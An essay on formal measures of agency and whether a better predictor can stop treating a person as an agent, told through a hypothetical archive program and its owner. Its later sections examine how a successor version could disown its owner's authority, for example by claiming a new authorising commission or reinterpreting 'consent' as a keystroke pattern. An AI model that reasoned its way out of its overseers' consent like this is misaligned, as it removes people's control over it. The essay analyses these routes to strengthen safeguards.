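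Suppose the archive program gains 6 points from learning whether its owner plans to sell her company and 2 points from learning whether she is at her desk, a ratio of 3. Once the program has a detailed model of her habits, it might gain 0.1 points from the first answer and 1 from the second, so the ratio falls to 0.1. But the ratio also depends on the program's goal. If its task changes from preparing documents to choosing her a birthday present, learning her wishes becomes more valuable again and the ratio rises, although neither she nor the program's ability to predict her has changed.

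### The price of computation

Demski's idea is that agency depends on the observer's computing power, so the same system can look like an agent to an observer with little of it and not to one with plenty. But Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who has proposed formal definitions of agency, thinks it makes sense to ascribe beliefs even to someone who reasons better than you do, because you may have evidence that they lack. For example, if you moved the cheese this morning, Alice may not know it, even if she is a genius.

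A formal definition of agency has to exclude goals invented to reward exactly what a system already does. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a system's behaviour is deterministic, meaning that it never depends on chance, if and only if it is the only optimal behaviour for some combination of goal and environment. So if being an agent meant doing what is best for some goal in some environment, every deterministic system would be an agent, including a lectern.

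Kosoy's definition avoids this by comparing costs. Let C be the cost of a program, which combines its length with the time and memory it needs, each at a set price. Let U be a goal, and D the cost of the beliefs that go with it. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a goal and beliefs such that every policy π′ that does at least as well by them satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D + g

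In other words, describing the goal and the beliefs takes few computing resources, but acting on them as well as this system does takes many. The rules of chess and the wish to win fit on a few pages, while a program that plays like a champion needs much more code, memory or calculation. The lectern fails this test because a program that stays still needs almost no resources. An invented goal that lists a system's exact moves also fails, because the list takes about as many resources as the behaviour it describes.

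The amount of agency now depends on how heavily calculation counts towards complexity. If it counts for almost nothing, a short program can play perfect chess by searching every possible game, so the gap between the complexity of the goal and the complexity of the play narrows. A comment on *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, an overview of Kosoy's research programme, suggests that a measure called ADAM has a similar weakness. Some programs that are clearly agents may score low on it, because an explicit procedure for finding the best option can be very simple.

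### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the choice between stances into a calculation, in which an observer uses a system's inputs and outputs to work out the probability that it is an agent. They call a system a *device* when it is described by a device model, and an *agent* when it is described by the goal it pursues. They accept that every physical system can be described both ways, so the probability measures how much sense each description makes to a particular observer.

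A falling stone makes more sense as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo includes a network that can choose strong moves without looking ahead. This network only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far simpler description than a list of its numerical settings.

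The calculation starts with a set of device models. Each model d gives a probability to the outputs y that the observer saw, given the inputs x, and each has a weight w_d that says how plausible it was beforehand. The *device mixture* is the weighted average of these probabilities:

M_d = Σ w_d × d(y | x)

The *agent mixture* does the same with goals instead of input-output rules:

M_g = Σ w_u × π_u(y | x)

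Here π_u is the probability of the outputs for an agent with goal u. To find it, the observer works out the best action for that goal at every step. It assumes that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε. Since it doesn't know ε, it averages over every value from 0 to 1. Suppose there are four possible actions, exactly one of them is best at each step, and the system chose it in T⁺ steps out of T. The average is then

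π_u = (1/3)^(T − T⁺) / [(T + 1) × B]

where B is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. The factor of ⅓ appears once for each mistake, because a mistaken agent could have taken any of three wrong actions. If the system never made a mistake, B is 1 and the whole expression is 1/(T + 1).

The observer starts by giving "agent" and "device" a probability of ½ each. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the *posterior*, the probability after seeing the behaviour:

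P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The logarithmic rule used earlier to score forecasts of leaks connects this to epistemic improvement. Each mixture's total logarithmic penalty is −ln M, so the posterior favours the mixture with the lower penalty.

One way to set the weights is to give each model a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and to ignore how long the program takes to run. But the device programs then include a general-purpose planner that works out the best action for any goal it is given. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, an observer with unlimited computing power could replace any agent description with a device description about 1,000 bits longer.

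Orseau and colleagues suggest weights that also penalise slow programs, which makes the planner much less attractive. They mention weights that reflect a particular observer's knowledge and computing power, too. Oddly, the planner counts as a device because it maps inputs to outputs, even though it predicts by computing what would best serve a goal. An observer who replaced an agent model with the planner would then call the system a device while still using a goal to predict it.

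### What happened in the grid world

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a yellow triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small maze containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The agent mixture has four goals, one for each balloon. The device mixture predicts the triangle's next move from its last move and the kind of square directly in front of it. There are four possible last moves and six kinds of square, which makes 24 situations. If the triangle has been in a situation N times and made a certain move n of those times, the device mixture gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 4) the next time, so every move starts with a probability of ¼.

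| What the triangle does | Penalty of the device mixture | Penalty of the agent mixture | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

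The long route to the blue balloon still counts as the work of an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a system with no goal would be unlikely to get there. In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. A simple rule for turning at walls predicted this much better than a desire to avoid walls did, and the posterior for "device" was 1.00.

The random run shows that the method can only compare the two mixtures. A model that always gave each move a probability of ¼ would have had a penalty of about 138.6, lower than either mixture's. The observer still ends up 92 per cent sure that the triangle is a device, because the method assumes that one of the two mixtures is right.

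In the run where the triangle changes target, the first version of the agent mixture assumed that the triangle kept the same goal throughout. Its penalty was 92.14, far worse than the device mixture's 64.49, so the triangle was almost certainly a device by this measure. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. The agent mixture's penalty fell to 30.30, and for the same path, the triangle was now almost certainly an agent.

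A better predictor can also see more agents, depending on what it has learned. An observer that learns more about mechanisms will tend to reclassify agents as devices, while one that learns more about goals may do the opposite. *Relative Abstracted Agency* allows for this, since an observer may treat something as a mechanism until it gets evidence that the thing is pursuing a goal. For example, biologists who discover that an animal hides food from rivals can predict its behavior better and have more reason to ascribe beliefs to it.

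*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds. Four balloons are easy to list as possible goals, but nobody can list every goal a person might have. The short list also excludes contrived goals. If the agent mixture included the goal of turning right at every wall, with enough weight, the method would classify the wall-follower as an agent too.

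### The same ten moves, two verdicts

The formula can also give opposite answers about the same behaviour. Suppose an observer sees a system make ten moves, and each is the single best move for the same one of four goals. The moves have a probability of 1/11 under that goal. Each goal has a weight of ¼, so that goal adds 1/44, or about 0.0227, to the agent mixture. The other three add almost nothing if the moves suit them badly.

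Suppose the observer's only device model guesses among the four moves. It gives the ten moves a probability of (¼)¹⁰, which is slightly less than one in a million. The posterior is

P(agent) = 0.0227 / (0.0227 + 0.00000095) ≈ 0.99996

Now the observer finds a second device model, which predicts each of the ten moves with probability 0.95. It gives the whole sequence a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599. If the two device models have a weight of ½ each, the device mixture is about 0.299, and the posterior becomes

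P(agent) = 0.0227 / (0.0227 + 0.299) ≈ 0.07

The observer was almost certain that the system was an agent and now thinks it is probably a device, although the ten moves are the same. The device weights are invented for illustration, but any weight above about 4 per cent for the second model, not only ½, would make "device" the more probable answer.

The new verdict may not last. If the system keeps making the best move, the posterior for "agent" rises back to about 0.46 after 100 moves and 0.99 after 200. The second device model keeps assigning 5 per cent probability to moves that never happen, while the probability the agent mixture assigns to mistakes steadily falls.

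For a lasting reversal, the device model has to predict something that the goal leaves out, such as the system's mistakes. Suppose the archive program's owner does what is best for her goals nine times out of ten, and a device model predicts everything she does, including her mistakes. If this model takes 1,000 bits to describe, its weight is 2^(−1000), so it starts far behind the agent model. But the agent model doesn't predict when she will make a mistake or which one she will make, so it loses an average of about 0.63 bits per decision to the device model, which overtakes it after roughly 1,600 decisions. If she never made a mistake, overtaking it would take more decisions than she could make in a lifetime. By this test, the program would therefore stop seeing its owner as an agent sooner if she made mistakes.

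Evidence from one setting also doesn't show which model will work in another. If someone moves the magenta balloon, a model that only records the triangle's route will fail, while a model of the triangle's goal will predict a new route. The same problem affects the intentional stance. Shah argues that a goal may fit a system's past behaviour perfectly without showing what the system will do in new circumstances. jbkjr replies that we can require a model that attributes goals to the system to predict its behaviour in new situations too, but accepts that we then need further assumptions about how the system works inside.

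### What has changed when the verdict changes?

The reversal shows that the best description of a system can change when the observer's models do. The calculation used the same ten moves both times, so the reversal isn't evidence that the system changed. If the system were a person, she wouldn't have noticed the observer finding its second model.

The posterior is the probability that the system is an agent, not the amount of agency it has. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes agency as something that comes in degrees and still needs a mathematical definition. But a posterior of 0.07 doesn't mean that the system has a small amount of agency, just as a 7 per cent chance of a broken leg doesn't mean that the leg is slightly broken.

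The better an observer is at predicting a system from its mechanism, the less it can learn about whether the system is an agent from not needing to ascribe agency to it. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is at least good evidence that it is an agent. If so, finding such ascriptions useless should count as evidence against. This may be right for observers like us, since we find them useful for people and useless for stones. But Nozick's Martians would find them useless for everything. They wouldn't need to ascribe goals to a trader whether or not traders are agents, so not needing to is no evidence either way.

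A commenter on Demski's idea compared agency to other useful simplifications. Someone who could track every molecule around a helium balloon could predict that it would rise without using the concept of density. The balloon would still be less dense than the surrounding air. The example doesn't prove that agency is like density, but it shows that a property can be present even when someone can make predictions without it.

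A method that looks only at behaviour can also miss what a system would have done in other circumstances. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is inadequate because outside constraints may stop a system from doing what it otherwise could. While Ulysses is tied to the mast, the device model "he stays where the ropes hold him" predicts his position perfectly but leaves out that he is still trying to reach the Sirens.

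McGregor and colleagues go further and doubt that anyone can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents by whether their behaviour is best for some task. In their approach, treating a system as an agent is always optional, and there are usually many ways to do it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) uses the term *as-if agent* for a system whose effects on the world are roughly rational decisions under a particular theory of rationality and particular settings for its cognitive abilities. So two observers with equal computing power could disagree about whether something is an agent because they have different theories of rationality.

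The archive program should therefore be cautious about its own verdicts. If it calculates a posterior probability of 0.07 that its owner is an agent, that figure depends on which device models and goals it included and how it weighted the models. The formula, like the scoring rules, doesn't measure her standing, so a low figure is no evidence that her consent has stopped counting.

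## What about an agent survives being fully predicted?

Dennett thinks Nozick's Martians could compute every movement on Wall Street and still miss a fact about the market. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they could predict exactly how his fingers would move as he dialled and how his vocal cords would vibrate as he spoke. But he could have dialled with the other hand, used different words or left the call to a colleague, and the market would have carried on in much the same way. The fact the Martians could miss is that all these movements amount to the same order.

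Dennett also imagines a contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They watch a woman answer a call from her husband, who will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to buy some wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate everything that happens on the road, including the car slowing down five miles away to avoid a collision. The Earthling's method works because people's beliefs and desires form a pattern that most events on the road don't change. Dennett says an observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective matter.

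A Martian could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had moved differently. It would then find that a vast range of movements leads to the same trades, which is the pattern Dennett means. A Martian that predicts only what actually happens may miss this pattern, but neither kind of prediction removes it.

### What makes a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For example, listing the dots in a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five evenly spaced black bars, a much shorter description will do.

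The last condition makes the pattern independent of the observer's skill. Suppose a quarter of the dots in the picture are the wrong colour. Someone who describes the bars and then lists the 225 wrong dots needs about 10 bits for each, or 2,250 bits, and may conclude that there is no pattern. But a more efficient code can record the same errors in about 730 bits, and the pattern exists whether or not anyone has worked out that code.

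A pattern can be real even if another description predicts better. In one of Dennett's examples, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and gets only 5 per cent wrong. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that it is making him rich with far less calculation. By Dennett's test both patterns are real, because each description is more efficient than listing every dot.

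His larger example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off. Anyone who knows this rule and the starting position can predict every later position. A large enough arrangement of cells could work as a computer and play chess against itself. An observer who recognised this could predict what comes next by looking for white's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The pattern of chess is there even though the rule already allows perfect prediction.

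The agent-device posterior compares the goal with the observer's best rival explanation, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares it with random guessing. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best forecast that assumes it wants cheese has an expected logarithmic penalty of 0.50, against 0.69 for guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

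We can apply this measure to the ten moves that looked like an agent's until the observer found a second device model. Each was the best of four moves, so the score is 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9. The new device model cut the posterior for "agent" from almost 1 to 0.07, but it wouldn't change this score, because device models aren't part of the formula.

Both approaches are too permissive. Dennett concedes that the intentional stance works at least a little for lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting the best way to the ground. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a mouse that always flees the cheese the same score as one that always reaches it. The score also depends on which options someone lists. A lectern scores 0 for the goal of staying put if that is its only listed option, but the full 0.69 if walking away is listed too. The owner's pattern of goals survives the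 archive program's improved model, but surviving in this sense doesn't distinguish her from the lectern.

### The balloon and the gas

The commenter who compared agency to density made a similar point against Demski, arguing that a balloon stays lighter than the surrounding air even for someone who has computed every molecule. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), an early note on Dennett's lecture, adds that concepts such as belief are meaningful only in approximate theories, and objects to requiring that they apply definitely in every possible state of the world. Density has the same limitation. It means little for a space that contains one molecule or none, but we can still use it for balloons.

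Demski replied that his worry was about the theory of agency. Expected utility theory is in many ways the best-developed account we have, but he thinks it makes no empirical predictions and has no clear connection to other ideas of optimisation. He compared this to studying entropy without a notion of uncertainty. Someone might understand a balloon atom by atom and notice that it swells when the air is warm, yet be unable to connect temperature to the atoms. If agency disappears when an observer knows everything, the theory may have left uncertainty out.

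Even if agency is more like entropy than density, full prediction need not remove it. Roughly, entropy measures how many arrangements of molecules are compatible with a few large-scale measurements, such as temperature and pressure. An observer who knows the exact arrangement can still calculate the entropy relative to temperature and pressure, and will get the same number as an engineer who knows only those two measurements. Similarly, even when Bob can calculate Alice's every step, he can still work out that someone who knew only her goal would have been right to expect her to find the cheese. Her Vingean agency is relative to limited knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't have to be Bob's.

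### Predicting a decision by making it

Some predictors succeed by reproducing the agent's reasoning. Suppose someone offers to buy the owner's company, and the archive program predicts that she will refuse. The prediction might be based on the fact that she has refused every offer that arrived in December. Or the program might simulate step by step how she weighs the price against her employees' jobs and her daughter's wish to take over.

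The program uses the owner's reasons to get its answer, so the detailed model doesn't show that those reasons have no effect. If the daughter changes her mind, the December rule still predicts a refusal, while the model may switch to acceptance just as the owner does. The program has copied the process by which the owner's reasons lead to her choice. If that process is what makes her an agent, she is still an agent after being predicted, and the copy may be one too.

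A process can sometimes be predicted correctly without being copied. Anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can predict that a clerk adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 will get 500,500, but the clerk's answer still comes from his addition. A successful shortcut can nevertheless raise the suspicion that the longer process makes no difference. If the December rule has never failed, perhaps the owner refuses offers out of habit and thinks up her reasons afterwards. Someone would have to change her reasons and see whether her decision changes, because more forecasts of the same kind won't settle the question.

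### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

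Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The values below are the mouse's chances of getting the cheese.

| What the mouse has learned about its world | Going right | Going left | Best choice |
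|---|---|---|---|
| The original set-up | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| The cheese is now on the left with probability 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| The ice now sends it the wrong way with probability 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both changes at once | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that switches sides in the second and third cases, and returns to the right in the fourth, is choosing its direction because of where that direction leads. If the experimenters then make the chance of getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.

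The mouse has to be able to find out about each change. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the trial many times under the new conditions, so that the mouse can learn them. If someone secretly moves the cheese in a single trial, the mouse will go to the usual place, but this isn't evidence against its being an agent.

Suppose a thermostat is set to keep a room at 20 degrees, and its heater is replaced with a cooler. At 18 degrees it switches the cooler on, and it leaves it running as the room falls to 17. The thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it doesn't respond to the change in what its action does. A second thermostat might also check whether the room got warmer after it switched the device on, and reverse its rule if the room got colder. It would soon run the cooler only when the room was too warm, so it would pass the test, at least for this change.

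Whether a thermostat adapts doesn't depend on how well anyone can predict it. An electrician who installs the cooler and waits will reach the same verdict as a Martian who calculates the result without touching anything. A poor observer may try the wrong changes or misread the outcome, but that affects only what the observer finds out.

The test also applies to the archive program's owner. She releases her accounts on the last Friday of every quarter, and a simple device model predicts this perfectly. Then she learns that under a new law she would lose a contract if she published them, and she refuses. If the device model still predicts a release, it was never complete. If it correctly predicts her refusal and what she would do under other laws, it contains all the evidence the test requires that she is an agent. The better the program's model covers such cases, the less reason the program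 has to deny that she is an agent.

Passing the test is easier to interpret than failing it. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every agent correctly, but the proof assumes, among other things, that agents respond optimally to every change. Real people may carry on out of habit for weeks after a change, or never hear of it. If the owner had been under anaesthetic when the law was passed, the accounts might have gone out as usual, and we would have learned nothing about whether she is an agent.

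### Does a choice of frame let the predictor back in?

The thermostat that failed the test would have passed if we had counted its designers as part of the system, because they would have built the thermostat differently if they had known that the device was a cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not. They reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy is frozen.

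Even the number of agents can depend on which variables the model includes. Some learning systems have an *actor*, which picks actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained to pick actions the critic rates highly, and the critic is trained to make accurate estimates. When the model includes all the variables, the test finds two agents. With fewer variables, it finds a single agent that pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate. MacDermott and colleagues add that someone has to decide by hand which variables describe particular events and which describe the mechanisms behind them.

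*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* turns this into a general objection. It takes four conditions for agency from earlier work and argues that applying any of them requires a prior choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

- An agent is an *individual*, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on the activity.
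- It is the *source of its own actions*. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall moves, but the movement began with the ball and its operator. To trace an action to its source, someone has to choose which causes to include in the model.
- It has a *goal*. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need some principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that are useful in explaining behaviour.
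- It *adapts* its behaviour to what it observes. A program that gives different answers to different questions adapts by one standard. By another it doesn't, because it always follows the same fixed rule.

Something is an agent only if it meets all four conditions, so whether it counts as one depends on all four choices, which together make up a *frame*. The paper calls these choices arbitrary. Its argument is philosophical, and it leaves to later work a mathematical definition of frames and a proof that agency depends on them.

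If the argument is right, the question of whether the owner is an agent has no answer until someone specifies a frame. But it doesn't follow that the answer changes with a better predictor. Speed also depends on a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train doing 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Once we have chosen the track as the frame, though, a child with a stopwatch and an engineer with radar are measuring the same speed, even if the radar measures it more accurately.

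The paper argues that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on the frame. For the verdict to depend on an observer's modelling power as well, the frame would have to depend on that power. This could happen through the third condition. If a goal counts only when it helps the observer to predict, then the Martians and their human neighbours are using different frames, and the traders can be agents in one and not in the other. The paper doesn't commit itself to choosing frames this way, and Kenton and colleagues' test offers an alternative that doesn't depend on modelling power. Under that test, a goal counts if the system would change its behaviour to keep achieving it.

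Some frames suit a given question better than others. The boundary should go around the thermostat if the question is whether it will cope with the new cooler, but should also include the designers if the question is why it suited the old heater so well.

An archive program that stops classifying its owner as an agent after an upgrade should therefore check whether it is still using the same variables. Suppose its new model has no variable for what she has heard about the consequences of her decisions. News about those consequences then can't change her behaviour in the model, so she will fail the test there, even though the dropped variable would have shown that she responds to reasons.

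### One behaviour, many agents

In the framework of McGregor and colleagues, complete knowledge of a system's behaviour doesn't reveal the correct account of its goals and beliefs. The observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, apart from any randomness in the system itself. The observer then looks for a goal and an imagined environment for which this behaviour is optimal. The environment may produce a "success" signal at any step, which the system can't see. The behaviour is optimal if it makes at least one success as likely as possible.

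Every system is optimal for at least one such combination, and usually for many. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* stresses that descriptions of a system's mechanism and of its goals explain the same behaviour in different ways and don't compete. In Orseau and colleagues' calculation, by contrast, any probability that "device" gains comes from "agent".

Different accounts of the same behaviour can disagree about what the system believes. In a case adapted from the paper, the archive program has to get one warning to its owner, and nobody confirms receipt. If its first message reached her, which is 90 per cent likely, she has left for the office. Otherwise she is still at home. The program sends its second message to her home. One observer says the program is sure she is at home. Another says it thinks she is probably at the office, but that a message there would be pointless because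 she would already have had the warning. Sending the second message to her home is the best choice under both accounts, so neither observer can use it to refute the other.

Dennett accepts a similar result for people. Two observers could interpret the same woman differently, each predict her well for years while dismissing their errors as noise, and still disagree about a crucial decision. He thinks there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes her real beliefs. The patterns exist regardless of who is looking, but the observer has to choose between them.

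Full prediction doesn't stop an observer from interpreting a system as an agent, but this shows little about the system, since an observer can interpret a lectern that way too. Any deterministic system can be said to believe that it must do exactly what it does or lose all hope of success. The framework has no way to rank that account below a sensible one. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* calls such a ranking a crucial missing component and suggests that the answer may lie in the limits on a real agent's memory and computation. Unlike the intervention test, the framework can't distinguish the owner from the lectern, so it gives the program no grounds for treating them alike.

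### Forecasts that an agent can defy

Suppose an owner always does the opposite of what the archive program announces. If the program has to announce either "she will approve" or "she will refuse", it cannot be right, even in principle. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability* because it holds even if the laws of physics completely determine her decision and the program has all those laws available.

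The program's announcement is one of the causes of her decision, so announcing a prediction can make it false. The program can still predict that she would refuse if it announced approval and approve if it announced refusal. Once its announcement is settled, it can therefore predict what she will actually do, but it can't announce a correct prediction to her.

The problem doesn't arise if the owner decides without seeing the program's forecast. Nothing in the argument then prevents the forecast from being correct every time. Nozick's Martians can therefore predict even the most stubborn Wall Street trader, as long as they don't reveal their forecasts.

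The ability to defy an announced forecast isn't a sign of agency either. A lamp wired to turn on when a screen shows "dark" and off when it shows "light" makes every forecast on the screen false, but it follows a fixed rule and would keep following it whatever its light caused. Conversely, an owner who does whatever the program forecasts may still respond to reasons in every other part of her life.

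A program can reveal its forecast by acting on it. If it predicts an approval and starts printing the accounts or books a courier, the owner may notice and change her mind. If she is determined to defy the forecast, the program can rely on it only if it does nothing she could detect until she has decided, at which point it could ask her instead.

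## Can a system that outgrows its makers coherently deny that they are agents?

The archive program may know that its owner responds to reasons and still doubt that it needs her permission. The burglar would also count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test, which checks whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Her standing therefore needs a separate argument, and McFadzean's framework provides one that doesn't depend on how hard she is to predict.

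According to the third-party notes on *IV.6 — Agenthood as a Fixed Point (AFP)*, McFadzean rejects any definition of an agent based on competence, intelligence, origin or outward behaviour, because a successor could use such a definition to deny that its makers are agents. For example, if an agent were anything that scored at least 100 on a planning test, version 20 of the archive program could raise the pass mark until only version 20 passed.

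McFadzean instead makes the status depend on the system's own coherence. Let Agent(s, x) mean that x is an agent for a system in state s, and RC(s) that the system is reflectively coherent in that state. With ¬ for "not", the definition is:

Agent(s, x) if and only if (¬Agent(s, x) ⇒ ¬RC(s))

The program must count its owner as an agent exactly when refusing would make the program incoherent. According to the notes, agenthood is "invariant under increased intelligence" because a better model doesn't change what coherence requires. *Axionic Agency — Interlude III*, a progress report on the framework, lists the revocation of standing among the failures the framework has closed.

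Standing goes only to agents in the system's authorisation lineage, the chain its authority comes from. According to McFadzean's main theorem on the subject, *No Asymmetric Sovereignty Denial*, a system can't coherently deny standing to an agent whose agency its own authorisation presupposes. The proof sketch is that the system relies on that agency to justify what it does, so denying the agent standing undermines its own justification.

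### What the definition permits

The definition uses the ordinary "if … then" of logic, which is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. We can therefore check every case:

| Is the program coherent? | Is the owner an agent? | ¬Agent ⇒ ¬RC | Does this fit the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | Yes |
| Yes | No | False | Yes |
| No | Yes | True | Yes |
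| No | No | True | No |

If the program is coherent, "yes" and "no" both fit, so the definition doesn't determine whether the owner is an agent. If the program is incoherent, only "yes" fits, for the owner, the burglar and every disk in the building. The definition is logically equivalent to "if the system is incoherent, x is an agent", which can't be what McFadzean meant. It fails the uniqueness question, one of the four to ask about a fixed-point argument, because for a coherent program it works like f(x) = x, where every value is a fixed point.

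The theorem has a similar problem. The notes define "the system's authorisation presupposes x" as "if x is not an agent, the lineage is invalid". If x is an agent, the "if" part is false, so the conditional is true. The program's authorisation would then presuppose the burglar, who isn't in the lineage, and the theorem would give him standing.

Both problems disappear if we read the conditionals as counterfactuals. We then compare two versions of the program that differ only in whether they count x as an agent, and x is an agent for the program if excluding x produces a contradiction that including x would avoid. Excluding the burglar produces no contradiction. An incoherent program no longer makes everything an agent, because a contradiction in its tax records remains whether x is included or excluded.

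This version needs a definition of coherence that doesn't presuppose who is an agent. The *Axionic Agency FAQ* avoids this circularity by defining reflective closure without mentioning anyone else, but the program can then keep its closure after it stops treating its owner as an agent. *The Alignment Closure Conditions* (2025), a roadmap for the framework, bases agenthood on coherent modelling, which seems to make the owner's status depend on the program's models again. Defining coherence to include treating every real agent as an agent would make the definition circular.

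### The argument from authority

A better candidate for the contradiction lies in what the program believes about its own authority:

1. The program has authority to release documents.
2. All this authority comes from the owner.
3. Only an agent can give authority.
4. So the owner is an agent.

The argument is valid, and it doesn't mention how well anyone can predict her. A program that accepts the first three statements and denies the fourth contradicts itself. The program also needs her to remain an agent, because it may release a document only on her instruction, and each instruction is a new exercise of her authority.

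But the program could avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the first three statements instead. It could stop releasing documents, claim authority from someone else, or hold that a thing without agency can give authority. The theorem rules out only relying on her authority while denying her agency.

The argument also can't establish that she is an agent. An executor has authority over an estate only if the will is genuine. If he finds that someone forged it, he has to stop, and his need for a genuine will is no evidence that he has one. Similarly, if the program discovers that its "owner" was a script, its need for an owner who is an agent doesn't make the script one. Yet McFadzean's definition seems to count the script as an agent, since excluding it would contradict the program's claim to authority. The best reply is that the program can restore coherence by giving up that claim,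 and then it no longer has to count the script as an agent. On this reply, whether something counts as an agent depends on a claim that the program is free to abandon.

*Structural Alignment II*, third-party notes on a paper dated 20 December 2025, makes the more ambitious claim that a system denies the premise of its own agency if it denies the standing of those who authorise its existence. The claim confuses authority with agency. Evolution produced human beings without being an agent, and people don't stop being agents when they learn this. Likewise, the archive program could be an agent even if its makers were not, though it might then have no right to release anybody's documents.

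Another difficulty arises when authority has more than one source. Suppose two sisters own the archive and either can authorise a release alone. Without the elder, the younger could still authorise releases, so the program's authorisation doesn't presuppose that the elder is an agent. The same reasoning applies to the younger. The program could therefore coherently deny that either sister is an agent, as long as it accepted that the other is. To prevent this, we can apply the test to each instruction instead of the whole lineage. If the program releases a letter because the elder sister told it to, it can't deny that she was an agent when she gave the instruction, even if her sister could have given the same one.

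### Would the status survive an upgrade?

Agent(s, x) refers to one state, so a proof about version 7 doesn't cover version 8. For agent status to be permanent, every permitted change would have to preserve the program's dependence on the owner. The notes support permanence by including epistemic integrity in coherence, but the Epistemic Integrity Theorem is about adopting a worse model, while the danger here comes from adopting a better one.

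Suppose version 8 claims that its authority comes from a public archive commission, which has signed a certificate for it. Version 8 can then deny that the owner is an agent without contradicting its claim to authority, since it no longer relies on hers. McFadzean's best reply is the *Delegation Invariance Theorem*. Third-party notes on *IV.2 — Delegation Invariance Theorem (DIT)* treat building a successor as a kind of self-modification, so that an agent can't escape its commitments by saying "my successor did it". If s′ is the state after the change, then

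Preserve(s, s′) = every commitment made in s is satisfied in s′

A reflectively closed agent endorses a change only if Preserve(s, s′) holds. So if version 7 has committed itself to acting only with the owner's consent, it can't endorse a version 8 that answers only to the commission.

The theorem follows immediately from the rule about endorsement, and it protects the owner only if version 7 made the commitment. Even then, the protection may not last beyond version 8. Version 8 might ask for the owner's consent every time, as version 7 required, without adopting the commitment itself. The one-step rule would then not stop it from endorsing a version 9 that never asks. The notes extend the result to any chain of endorsed successors, but this follows from the single step only if each successor adopts the commitment and remains reflectively closed.

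According to the notes, commitments must also keep their meaning, through either a stable ontology or a verified translation. If version 8's better model has no variable for "owner", someone must decide what "the owner's consent" now refers to. Translating that phrase as "a keystroke pattern" would satisfy the old wording but remove the person it was about. Checking a successor may also be impractical, and a program that can't establish that version 8 keeps the commitment has to go without version 8.

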